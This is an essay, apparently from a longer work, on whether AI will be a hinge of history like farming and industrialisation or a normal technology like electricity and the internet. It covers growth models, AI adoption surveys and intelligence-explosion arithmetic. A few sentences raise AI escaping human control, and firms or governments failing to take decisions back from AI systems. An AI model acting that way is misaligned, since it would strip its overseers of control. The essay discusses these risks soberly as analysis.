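Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for measures of human welfare and power that go back to 1000 BCE. He found six he could use: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, the energy people capture, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. All six were nearly flat for most of that time, and all bend sharply upwards soon after 1800. He uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of average income, which are in dollars adjusted for differences in prices:

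| Date | World income per head (1990 international dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ancient times to 1800 | about 90 to 200 |
| 1850 | 300 |
| 1900 | 679 |
| 2000 | 6,539 |

Before 1800, income per head varied by a factor of about two. Over the next two centuries it rose more than thirtyfold. Average life expectancy had probably stayed between 25 and 30 years, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-1800 peak. Wars and plagues had far smaller effects. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed nearly a tenth of the world's people, yet neither changed the trends permanently.

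Muehlhauser found no long-run figures for happiness or social life, and his data on energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West. He leaves out farming, the most plausible rival to industrialisation, because there is too little data from when it began. He also assumes that industrialisation caused most of the improvement, and admits that this is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

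The change looked less impressive to people living through it. In Britain, where it began, living standards stagnated and even fell slightly in the late eighteenth century. According to a summary by AIER, an American free-market institute, income per head rose 32% between 1800 and 1850, and a broader measure of welfare rose 39%. A column republished by the Economic History Society reports that declining health halted progress in overall wellbeing in the 1840s. Most of the gains in the table came later, well after the people who built the first factories had died.

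Industrialisation still took far less time than the shift to farming. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution to about 1760 to 1830, and most of Muehlhauser's worldwide trends turn upwards between 1800 and 1880. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, calls the industrial revolution "a phase transition in economic history". Growth has continued ever since, whereas earlier bursts of prosperity faded.

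### Could industry have begun elsewhere, or not at all?

Muehlhauser thinks several conditions had to coincide for an industrial revolution to happen. Some people in the ancient Mediterranean did experimental science, Heron built a working steam engine, and an unknown craftsman made a mechanical computer, yet no industrial revolution followed. Historians disagree about what eighteenth-century Britain had that the ancient Mediterranean lacked.

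Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the lower Yangzi region of China was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. Both were running short of land and fuel. England escaped these shortages because it had accessible coal, and because colonies and slave plantations in the Americas supplied goods that it would otherwise have needed its own land to produce. If he is right, the location of coal deposits and the conquest of the Americas strongly influenced where industry began.

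Robert Allen emphasises prices in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). British workers were expensive and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labour with fuel could pay for themselves in Britain when they would have lost money in France or India. Engineers then improved the machines until they were worth buying elsewhere. On this account no single inventor was essential, since others would have had the same incentive to develop the machines. But if British wages had been low, industrialisation might have come much later.

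Mokyr gives more weight to ideas. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he describes a community of European scholars who believed that studying nature could improve everyday life. Europe's political divisions protected them, because a writer in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory. On this account, industrialisation could have failed more easily than on Allen's, because a single empire ruling the continent might have suppressed the new thinking before it produced much.

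The evidence can't settle whether industrialisation would have happened without Britain, though it nearly settles the equivalent question for farming, which arose independently about ten times. Industry arose once and other countries then copied it, so nobody can observe how long China or France would have taken without the British example. The delay might have been fifty years or a thousand, but even a thousand years is a small part of a very long future.

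Where industrialisation began could matter more than when. Britain and its neighbours used their early lead in ships and guns to rule much of the world, and they spread their languages, laws and religions. If Qing China had built the first steamships, people in Africa and the Americas might now speak different languages and expect different things of a government. The military lead soon shrank, because Japan, Russia and eventually China industrialised too, but the cultural effects may last. If they do, the place where industrialisation began will have had a lasting influence on the future. Farming probably had no comparable effect, because it began separately in many places.

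### What could people at the time have done?

Nobody decided to bring about agriculture. People in Mexico and Central America grew squash about 10,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before they began to domesticate the maize and beans that would support full-time farmers. The first people to plant squash could not have foreseen cities, taxes or slavery. Even someone who did could have achieved little by persuading her own band to stop, because neighbouring bands would have carried on and their descendants would probably have taken the land eventually.

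People in industrialising Britain could read, in some cases vote, and argue in print about what was happening, but their best theories misled them. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep using up any gains in food production, leaving most people poor. That was a reasonable reading of the previous 3,000 years, as the table shows, but within a few decades it no longer described Britain. Burning coal was perhaps the most lasting thing the industrialists did, since some of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for thousands of years. Nobody calculated how much it might warm the planet until Svante Arrhenius in 1896.

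People in industrialising Britain could change some things on purpose. Campaigners persuaded Parliament to limit children's working hours and to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that economic change did not make abolition inevitable, so the campaigners may have altered the values of the whole industrial world. If so, abolition is the best example from either transition of people steering towards a better long-run future. But the campaigners were trying to end a cruelty they could see, and did not need to predict how industry would develop.

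People living through early industrialisation could not influence most of the new possibilities it opened up. No one in 1800 had imagined nuclear weapons, so a reformer then couldn't negotiate a treaty on them. Nor did the reformer have any particular reason to think that advice about them would survive until 1945, when people had to decide what to do with them.

### Influence without foresight

There is a good case that earlier people also had great influence. The founders of religions, states and empires affected what billions of people believe and how they are governed. Muehlhauser's charts would not show most of this, because a world of Buddhists and a world of Christians could have the same income and life expectancy. Alesina and colleagues cite several studies in which old institutions affected modern attitudes. For example, Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages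 seem to have more civic trust today as a result. If such effects can last indefinitely, a preacher with few followers may have influenced the long-run future more than anyone who worked on the steam engine.

Religions also look more contingent than farming. Ten peoples took up farming independently, but it is hard to believe that another Arabian prophet would have written much the same Koran if Muhammad had died as a child. Some features of religions and states may be less contingent, because rulers who could raise armies and collect taxes tended to conquer those who couldn't, whatever their religion. Later believers have also reinterpreted their founders so freely that it is difficult to tell how much of the founders' influence remains. Two thousand years is too short to show that an effect will last for a million years.

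By MacAskill's measure, founders who could not have known what would follow were not influential. But some rulers did try to guide later generations. Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BCE, ordered his moral teachings carved into rocks and pillars so that his descendants would follow them. His dynasty fell about fifty years after his death, and people eventually forgot how to read the script. James Prinsep deciphered it in 1837. Ashoka also sponsored Buddhism, then a fairly small Indian religion, which now has hundreds of millions of followers, most of them outside India.

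## Is AI closer to electricity and the internet?

Agriculture and industrialisation are demanding comparisons for AI, and sceptics prefer to compare it with electricity or the internet. Both changed daily life in most of the world, but few people call them hinges of history. Economists class both as general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these features in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) and gave the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples. If AI is another general-purpose technology of this kind, it will probably make people a good deal richer over several decades, and later generations will still face most of the big choices about the long-run future.

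### Why the gains come late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg trace the delay to the way inventions depend on one another. A cheaper electric motor makes it worth designing an electric sewing machine, and sales of sewing machines make it worth designing a better motor. But each company earns little of what the other gains from its work, so innovation tends to be "too little, too late", and both companies end up worse off than if each had done more.

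The economic historian Paul David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) when economists were puzzling over Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that the same had once been true of electricity. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half only around 1920.

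A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large savings came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, build cheaper single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and managers who knew how to lay them out, and few owners would demolish a sound factory to get them. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and the economist Paul David credited electric motors with about half of the acceleration.

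Firms that adopt AI don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out, so the delay could be shorter this time. But their procedures and training still have to change, and sometimes the law does too.

### The internet

The internet passes the test of size, though less clearly than its place in daily life would suggest. It cut the cost of communication almost to nothing, as Makrehchi notes, and it transformed shopping, news and politics, but its effect on output was modest. According to the economist Chad Syverson (2017), American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. Ten years at the faster rate left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the old rate, and part of that gain came from faster chips and better-run shops rather than the internet. By comparison, world income per head is now many times what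 it was in 1800.

These statistics leave out much of the benefit of free services such as maps and search engines. Syverson concluded that these omissions probably couldn't explain the slowdown after 2004.

Some of the internet's effects look persistent. Internet traffic still uses the basic rules for passing data between networks that ARPANET, an American research network, adopted in 1983. The dominant companies have changed more often. AOL and MySpace once seemed secure, but both lost their dominance.

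Some kind of worldwide network was probably coming anyway. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently worked out how to send messages in small packets, and millions of French households were using the Minitel online service in the 1980s. It was less certain that the network would be open. In 1993 the physics laboratory CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, whereas a company that owned it might have charged for every page. But there is no obvious reason why that difference would have lasted for centuries.

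In the internet's early years, people could not tell where it was leading. In 2000 Bill Clinton joked that China's attempts to control it were like trying to nail jelly to a wall, but the Chinese government went on to censor it quite effectively. Few people call the internet a hinge of history, mainly because governments of every kind have adapted it to their purposes and their successors can adapt it again. However, AI companies trained their language models largely on text from the web, so if AI turns out to be pivotal, the internet will have mattered to the long-run future for a reason its builders did not have in mind.

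### What "normal technology" means

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for comparing AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The word "normal" is misleading, since they apply it to both of those technologies. They expect AI to have profound effects over decades, and they think it could eventually automate most mental work, as machines have done with most physical work. They deny that this will happen suddenly or that AI will escape human control.

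Their argument depends on separating three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Through diffusion, people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. In the slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applies this to programming. The language model comes first, followed by a code editor built around it. Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people may rely on software made for them individually.

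Invention can be very fast without contradicting the argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor think tests of AI exaggerate its usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that is harder to mark, such as preparing court filings.

Turning a method into a product takes longer where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving brought in more data and more data improved the driving. The process took over two decades because they couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Products can also fail in ways that tests miss. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had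 seemed accurate in the company's own trials but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

Diffusion is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because people can understand how they work. Even where safety is not an issue, people take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

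On this view, AI does good or harm only when someone puts it to use, so people have many opportunities to steer it. Regulators can require trials, firms can restrict what a system may do, and courts can award damages. More and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. People would have plenty of influence over AI, but they would exert it through thousands of decisions across many industries and decades, and they could later revise most of those decisions. A transition like that fails the test of concentration in time, and probably the test of persistence.

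Improvements in AI models are consistent with all of this. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. They thought it strange that readers had adopted their view after a disappointing model release, since the release was not evidence for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although a government could use AI to gain lasting power over its rivals or its own citizens. They also decline to look beyond the world they describe, arguing that people at the start of the industrial revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity or computers. But Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, so someone could accept everything in the essay and still think that AI will settle the long-run future in, say, 2150.

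### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. That November the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.

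Their agreement depends on defining strong AGI as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Until then, if AI automates one part of a job, people will move to another part, and the parts that remain will slow the whole job. Both sides also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has yet solved the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own.

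Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how developers could reach strong AGI. The first three expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI can do all of AI research. In the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe anyone can build it in a laboratory. They think developers would need long experience of using the systems in the real world, and they think people will still outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

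Some of the shared predictions already look cautious. All five thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after that prediction, Clark cited AI-proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, though it is debatable how independently AI produced them. It is too early to test the prediction that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

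### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the most useful survey of AI use by businesses. It questions 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each one answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services", and about 10% had, according to TechInformed. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the figure jumped, so the two series can't be compared.

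On the wider question, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to figures the consultancy Kent Applied compiled in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later that month, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The change made little difference to the answers, and the share was 25.0% on 1 November.

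About 41% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. In the same survey, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by late July 21.8% were. Firms seem to have predicted their own use accurately, and so far there is no sign of a sudden rush to adopt AI.

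Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things:

- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of individuals who used generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025. Many people evidently use it without their employer counting as an adopter.
- The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. The figure seems to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are not a cross-section of American firms.
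- Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Of the owners using AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce.

If the Census figure keeps rising by about eight points a year, half of American firms will be using AI by the end of 2029, seven years after the launch of ChatGPT. Electric motors took almost four decades to supply half of factory power. But the Census counts a firm as using AI if it has used it for anything in the past two weeks, whereas David measured the share of power that motors supplied. The closer comparison is the share of working hours that involved AI, which was 0.5% to 3.5% in 2024, about where electric motors stood in the 1890s. The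 AI share has surely risen since.

Profits have been slower to respond. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but the share who saw any contribution to operating profit was essentially unchanged from the year before, at 37%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Only 12% said they were expanding the use of AI agents in their IT departments, and 3% in manufacturing. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The gap between reported productivity and profit may be partly an illusion, because people are bad at judging their own productivity, but it is also what David's account of factory electrification would lead one to expect.

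### From code to finished software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone else, so large gains should appear first in their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer from the same week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous twelve weeks. Comparing developers within the same year would have been misleading because many apparent non-adopters were privately using AI.

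The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended. For developers who had adopted all three, the increase shrank at each step towards a finished product.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
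| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other, at 0.25. That is low. To see what it implies, take a single stage of production in which the code coming in (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and count equally:

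output = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Output rises by 26% if A rises tenfold, or even if the supply of code is infinite. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would put a ceiling on output.

Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

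The ceiling applies only while people remain necessary, and it may be able to rise. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while the three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. Because the developers chose to adopt the tools, the study can't rule out other differences between them and the comparison group as firmly as an experiment could. It also leaves out software that companies write only for their own use, including most of the code AI companies write to build their next models.

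### A technology that does research

That omission points to the main objection. Unlike dynamos, which could not design better dynamos or reorganize a factory, AI systems can already do some of the work of inventing new methods, and they may come to do much of the work of fitting those methods into a business. If they can do enough research to restore the feedback loop that Karnofsky describes, the important changes could begin inside a few AI companies, whose staff know the technology well, have strong reasons to use it, and don't need a regulator's permission to rewrite their own software. The Census survey could miss this entirely, because it counts an AI company as one firm, like any other business.

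Programmers have shown that a willing profession can adopt AI quickly. *Agentic Much* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces left by coding agents, which came into wide use in the first half of 2025. It estimates that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted them by 21 February 2026.

Earlier general-purpose technologies didn't make decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to predict that chief executives would hand most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that an AI able to run a company would have to think much as people do, and that no reasonable sense of "normal" covers such a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that executives would still be free to ignore the AI's advice. But if companies that followed it did better, the others might feel forced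 to follow it too.

They answer that the main obstacles to research lie outside the AI. An AI can't find out whether a drug works without trying it on patients, or test an economic policy without imposing it on people, and improving its own design won't change that. They add that AI researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas, so more papers won't necessarily mean faster progress. They concede in a newsletter footnote, though, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

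Their answer is convincing about medicine and most of the economy. It is less convincing on whether AI is a hinge of history, because a technology can have decisive effects without spreading widely. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy even though only nine countries have them. If AI gave one company or government a large enough advantage, it might not matter how widely others used it.

### What would settle the argument

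Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the two camps disagree less about AI than about how history works. They recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His example is a good reason to distrust smooth curves, but it doesn't show that AI can't speed up research, since Adams had no particular mechanism in mind and the believers in AI do.

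Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI continues the usual pattern of technological change or breaks from it. AI fits the pattern if simple trends still predict its performance, people still oversee its improvement, audits reduce harm, chips and energy still limit it, and schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years. Passing the first test is weak evidence of continuity, because growth can be both predictable and explosive. The second test, whether people still oversee AI's improvement, bears most directly on the dispute.

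Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if AI did more and more of the work in AI companies but new methods didn't arrive much faster, because experiments or human judgement held up progress. It would also be stronger if profits rose only after firms had reorganised, as happened with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

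One sign of a break would be a new generation of coding tools that raised releases nearly as much as it raised commits, which would mean that people were no longer the bottleneck. Faster progress at an AI company even as it used fewer human researchers would be stronger evidence. So would firms or governments trying and failing to take decisions back from AI systems, since Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on people being able to take them back.

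## Could AI speed up technological change as industrialisation did?

If AI breaks from the pattern of electricity and the internet, the closest precedents are farming and industry, because the world economy grew much faster after each of them. Several economists have used estimates of world output over thousands of years to judge whether growth could jump again.

### Jumps or a curve

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, periods when output doubles at regular intervals. He fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years.

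| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4850 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and it doubles about 140 times as fast under industry as it did under farming. If a new mode of growth brought a similar increase, world output would double every one to three weeks.

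Hanson based the pattern on only two such jumps, or three if one counts the earlier growth of animal brains. Events have not followed it closely either. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, three times as long as it should under the industrial mode. When Hanson wrote, the figure was about 15 years, and he attributed the gap to a slow, still unfinished transition from farming. His method also implied that the next mode had been due in 1976 or 1996.

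Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single accelerating curve instead. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his model is:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before. Intervals that shrink like this add up to a finite total, so the equation reaches infinite output at a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047.

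Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, which would violate the laws of physics. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day there were a little over eight billion people. Output has also grown more slowly than Roodman's own curve predicts, since an explosion in 2047 would require output to double within about nine years of 2019. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

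In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel objects that the early data are too poor to show steady acceleration. The best-known estimates of population between 10,000 and 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book. A curve fitted to these numbers may only reproduce someone's assumptions about ancient populations. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a long acceleration.

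Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 may be worthless, but that discarding them also removes some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration. He thinks the better data since 1500 clearly favour continuous acceleration. In an older post, *Hyperbolic growth*, he listed how long world output took to double: 200 years for the doubling that ended in 1765, 100 for 1860, 40 for 1900, and 15 for 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and growth has not accelerated since.

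Roodman, in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, accepts that growth may have sped up in separate episodes and that all of them may be over. But he doubts that this makes another acceleration less likely. If each new growth mode arrived sooner and grew faster than the last, as Hanson's reasoning suggests, output would again head towards infinity. By contrast, Philippon (2023) finds in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Those amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this view, percentage growth should gradually fall unless something causes another step up.

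History therefore shows that growth can speed up enormously, but it doesn't help much in predicting when, so a forecast about AI has to be based mainly on what AI could do.

### Why more researchers mean faster growth

Ideas differ from most goods because any number of people can use the same one at once. An algorithm that one person discovers can improve every computer in the world, so a bigger population, which contains more inventors, can make everyone richer. But ideas become harder to find, so progress slows down if the number of researchers stays the same.

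Both facts fit the feedback loop that Karnofsky describes. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that growth could accelerate as long as extra output led to more people, but not after that link broke.

AI could restore the link because a company can copy a trained AI system onto as many chips as it can buy, without spending twenty years educating each copy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year, a rate at which world output would double in less than three years.

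### When would AI research explode?

A narrower version of this loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could start sooner because it needs only AI companies and their computers. A rapid rise in AI capability driven by this loop is called an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His claim was too strong, because each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress would slow down.

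Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When software quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful work, for example by running twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. By the definition of r, each doubling of software quality multiplies the total research done so far by 2^(1/r). The new research needed for the next doubling grows by the same factor. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time that each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is:

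2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, this comes to 0.89, and each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, it comes to 1.35, and each doubling takes 35% more time. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take just over three years with r at 1.2 and almost 27 years with r at 0.7.

If r stayed above 1 forever, software quality would become infinite within a finite time. In practice, every task needs some minimum amount of computation, and r would fall as researchers used up the easier improvements. An explosion could still greatly improve AI before then.

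Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. A 2025 model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought uses values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability.

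The data for this calculation are too rough to show whether an explosion would happen. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect for large models include efficiency growth of 2.5-fold, 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total number of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole tripled every year, r would be about 0.8 on the lowest of these efficiency estimates, 1.0 to 1.1 on the middle ones, and 2.1 on the highest.

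### A century in a decade

An intelligence explosion would matter to the rest of the world only if the resulting AI also sped up other kinds of research. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that it would. They think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

They start from the growth of research effort, which for humans is less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of AI work developers get from each unit of computing power grows about tenfold. Together these allow the "population" of AI systems at a given level of ability to grow about 25-fold a year.

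Suppose AI's contribution to research grows 25-fold a year and equals the human contribution in some particular year. A year earlier, it was 4% of the human total, and a year later it would be 25 times the human total. Total research effort would rise about thirteenfold in the year after the two were equal. People who judged AI by its contribution to science could therefore consider it minor until shortly before it overtook the human contribution.

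The growth need not stay nearly that fast to fit a century of progress into a decade. Research effort that rises 4% a year grows about fiftyfold in a century. If a century of progress takes that fiftyfold rise, effort must grow by 48% a year to achieve it in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's growth to slow. They think the largest training runs could use about 10,000 times more computing power before electricity supply and other limits stop them from growing, probably within a decade.

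They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly because researchers can test many ideas by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would advance more slowly because they depend on expensive or lengthy experiments.

The calculation is persuasive about the quantity of thinking that AI could supply. It doesn't show that thinking is what research mostly lacks.

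### What could slow it down

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other development work.

The formula for r can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Suppose research effort depends on researchers and computing in proportion to what companies spend on them. Doubling the number of AI researchers while computing stays fixed then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, that is 41% longer, whereas without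 the limit on computing each doubling would take 11% less time than the last.

This example probably overstates the problem. Companies keep buying chips, better algorithms reduce the computing that many experiments need, and good researchers can learn more from each experiment. Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing, but the results so far are inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

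AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the system. Suppose half the computing in a training run goes on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for the first process, the run would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It seems especially likely where AI can easily check its own results, as when it makes existing code run faster, and less likely where progress depends on a new design that takes months to test.

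Progress inside an AI company might not transfer to the outside world either. The post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* warns that AI systems sealed in a data centre could keep getting better at passing tests without improving at much else. They would need to practise real jobs and experience failing at them. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar possibility in their model by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the economy grew at about the same rate as before.

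### Toby Ord's case against an explosion

Ord thinks misaligned AI is the greatest existential risk of this century, but he considers an explosion in AI research unlikely. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the possibility was still credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI.

Much of Ord's case concerns research judgement. AI systems can write code and run simple experiments, but researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice which problems are important, and occasionally invent a new approach. Ord says current systems have not shown they can do these things. In mathematics, AI has disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Ord finds this impressive, but he would be more impressed if AI created a new field, as Claude Shannon did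 with information theory. Calculators and algebra software each took over a large part of mathematicians' work without making mathematicians unnecessary.

How much judgement matters depends on what AI research still requires. If it mainly requires many small adjustments to existing designs, current methods might be enough, and Ord accepts that progress could then be explosive. But progress could stall if research requires rare ideas as important as neural networks. Even if AI had every human research skill, problems might get harder as fast as the AI improved.

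He also has other reasons to doubt that the recent pace can continue. Developers have made their largest gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer and reward the AI for correct ones, but few jobs allow this. An AI might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn to run one in the same way. Companies raised their computing power partly by spending more and by taking over chips that other industries would have used, and neither can go on indefinitely.

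Finally, Ord thinks that an extremely intelligent AI might start out like a brilliant graduate, able to learn faster than any human colleague but without the experience to run Apple. Some of that experience takes years to acquire because the relevant events have not yet happened. He guesses that this could delay AI by six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

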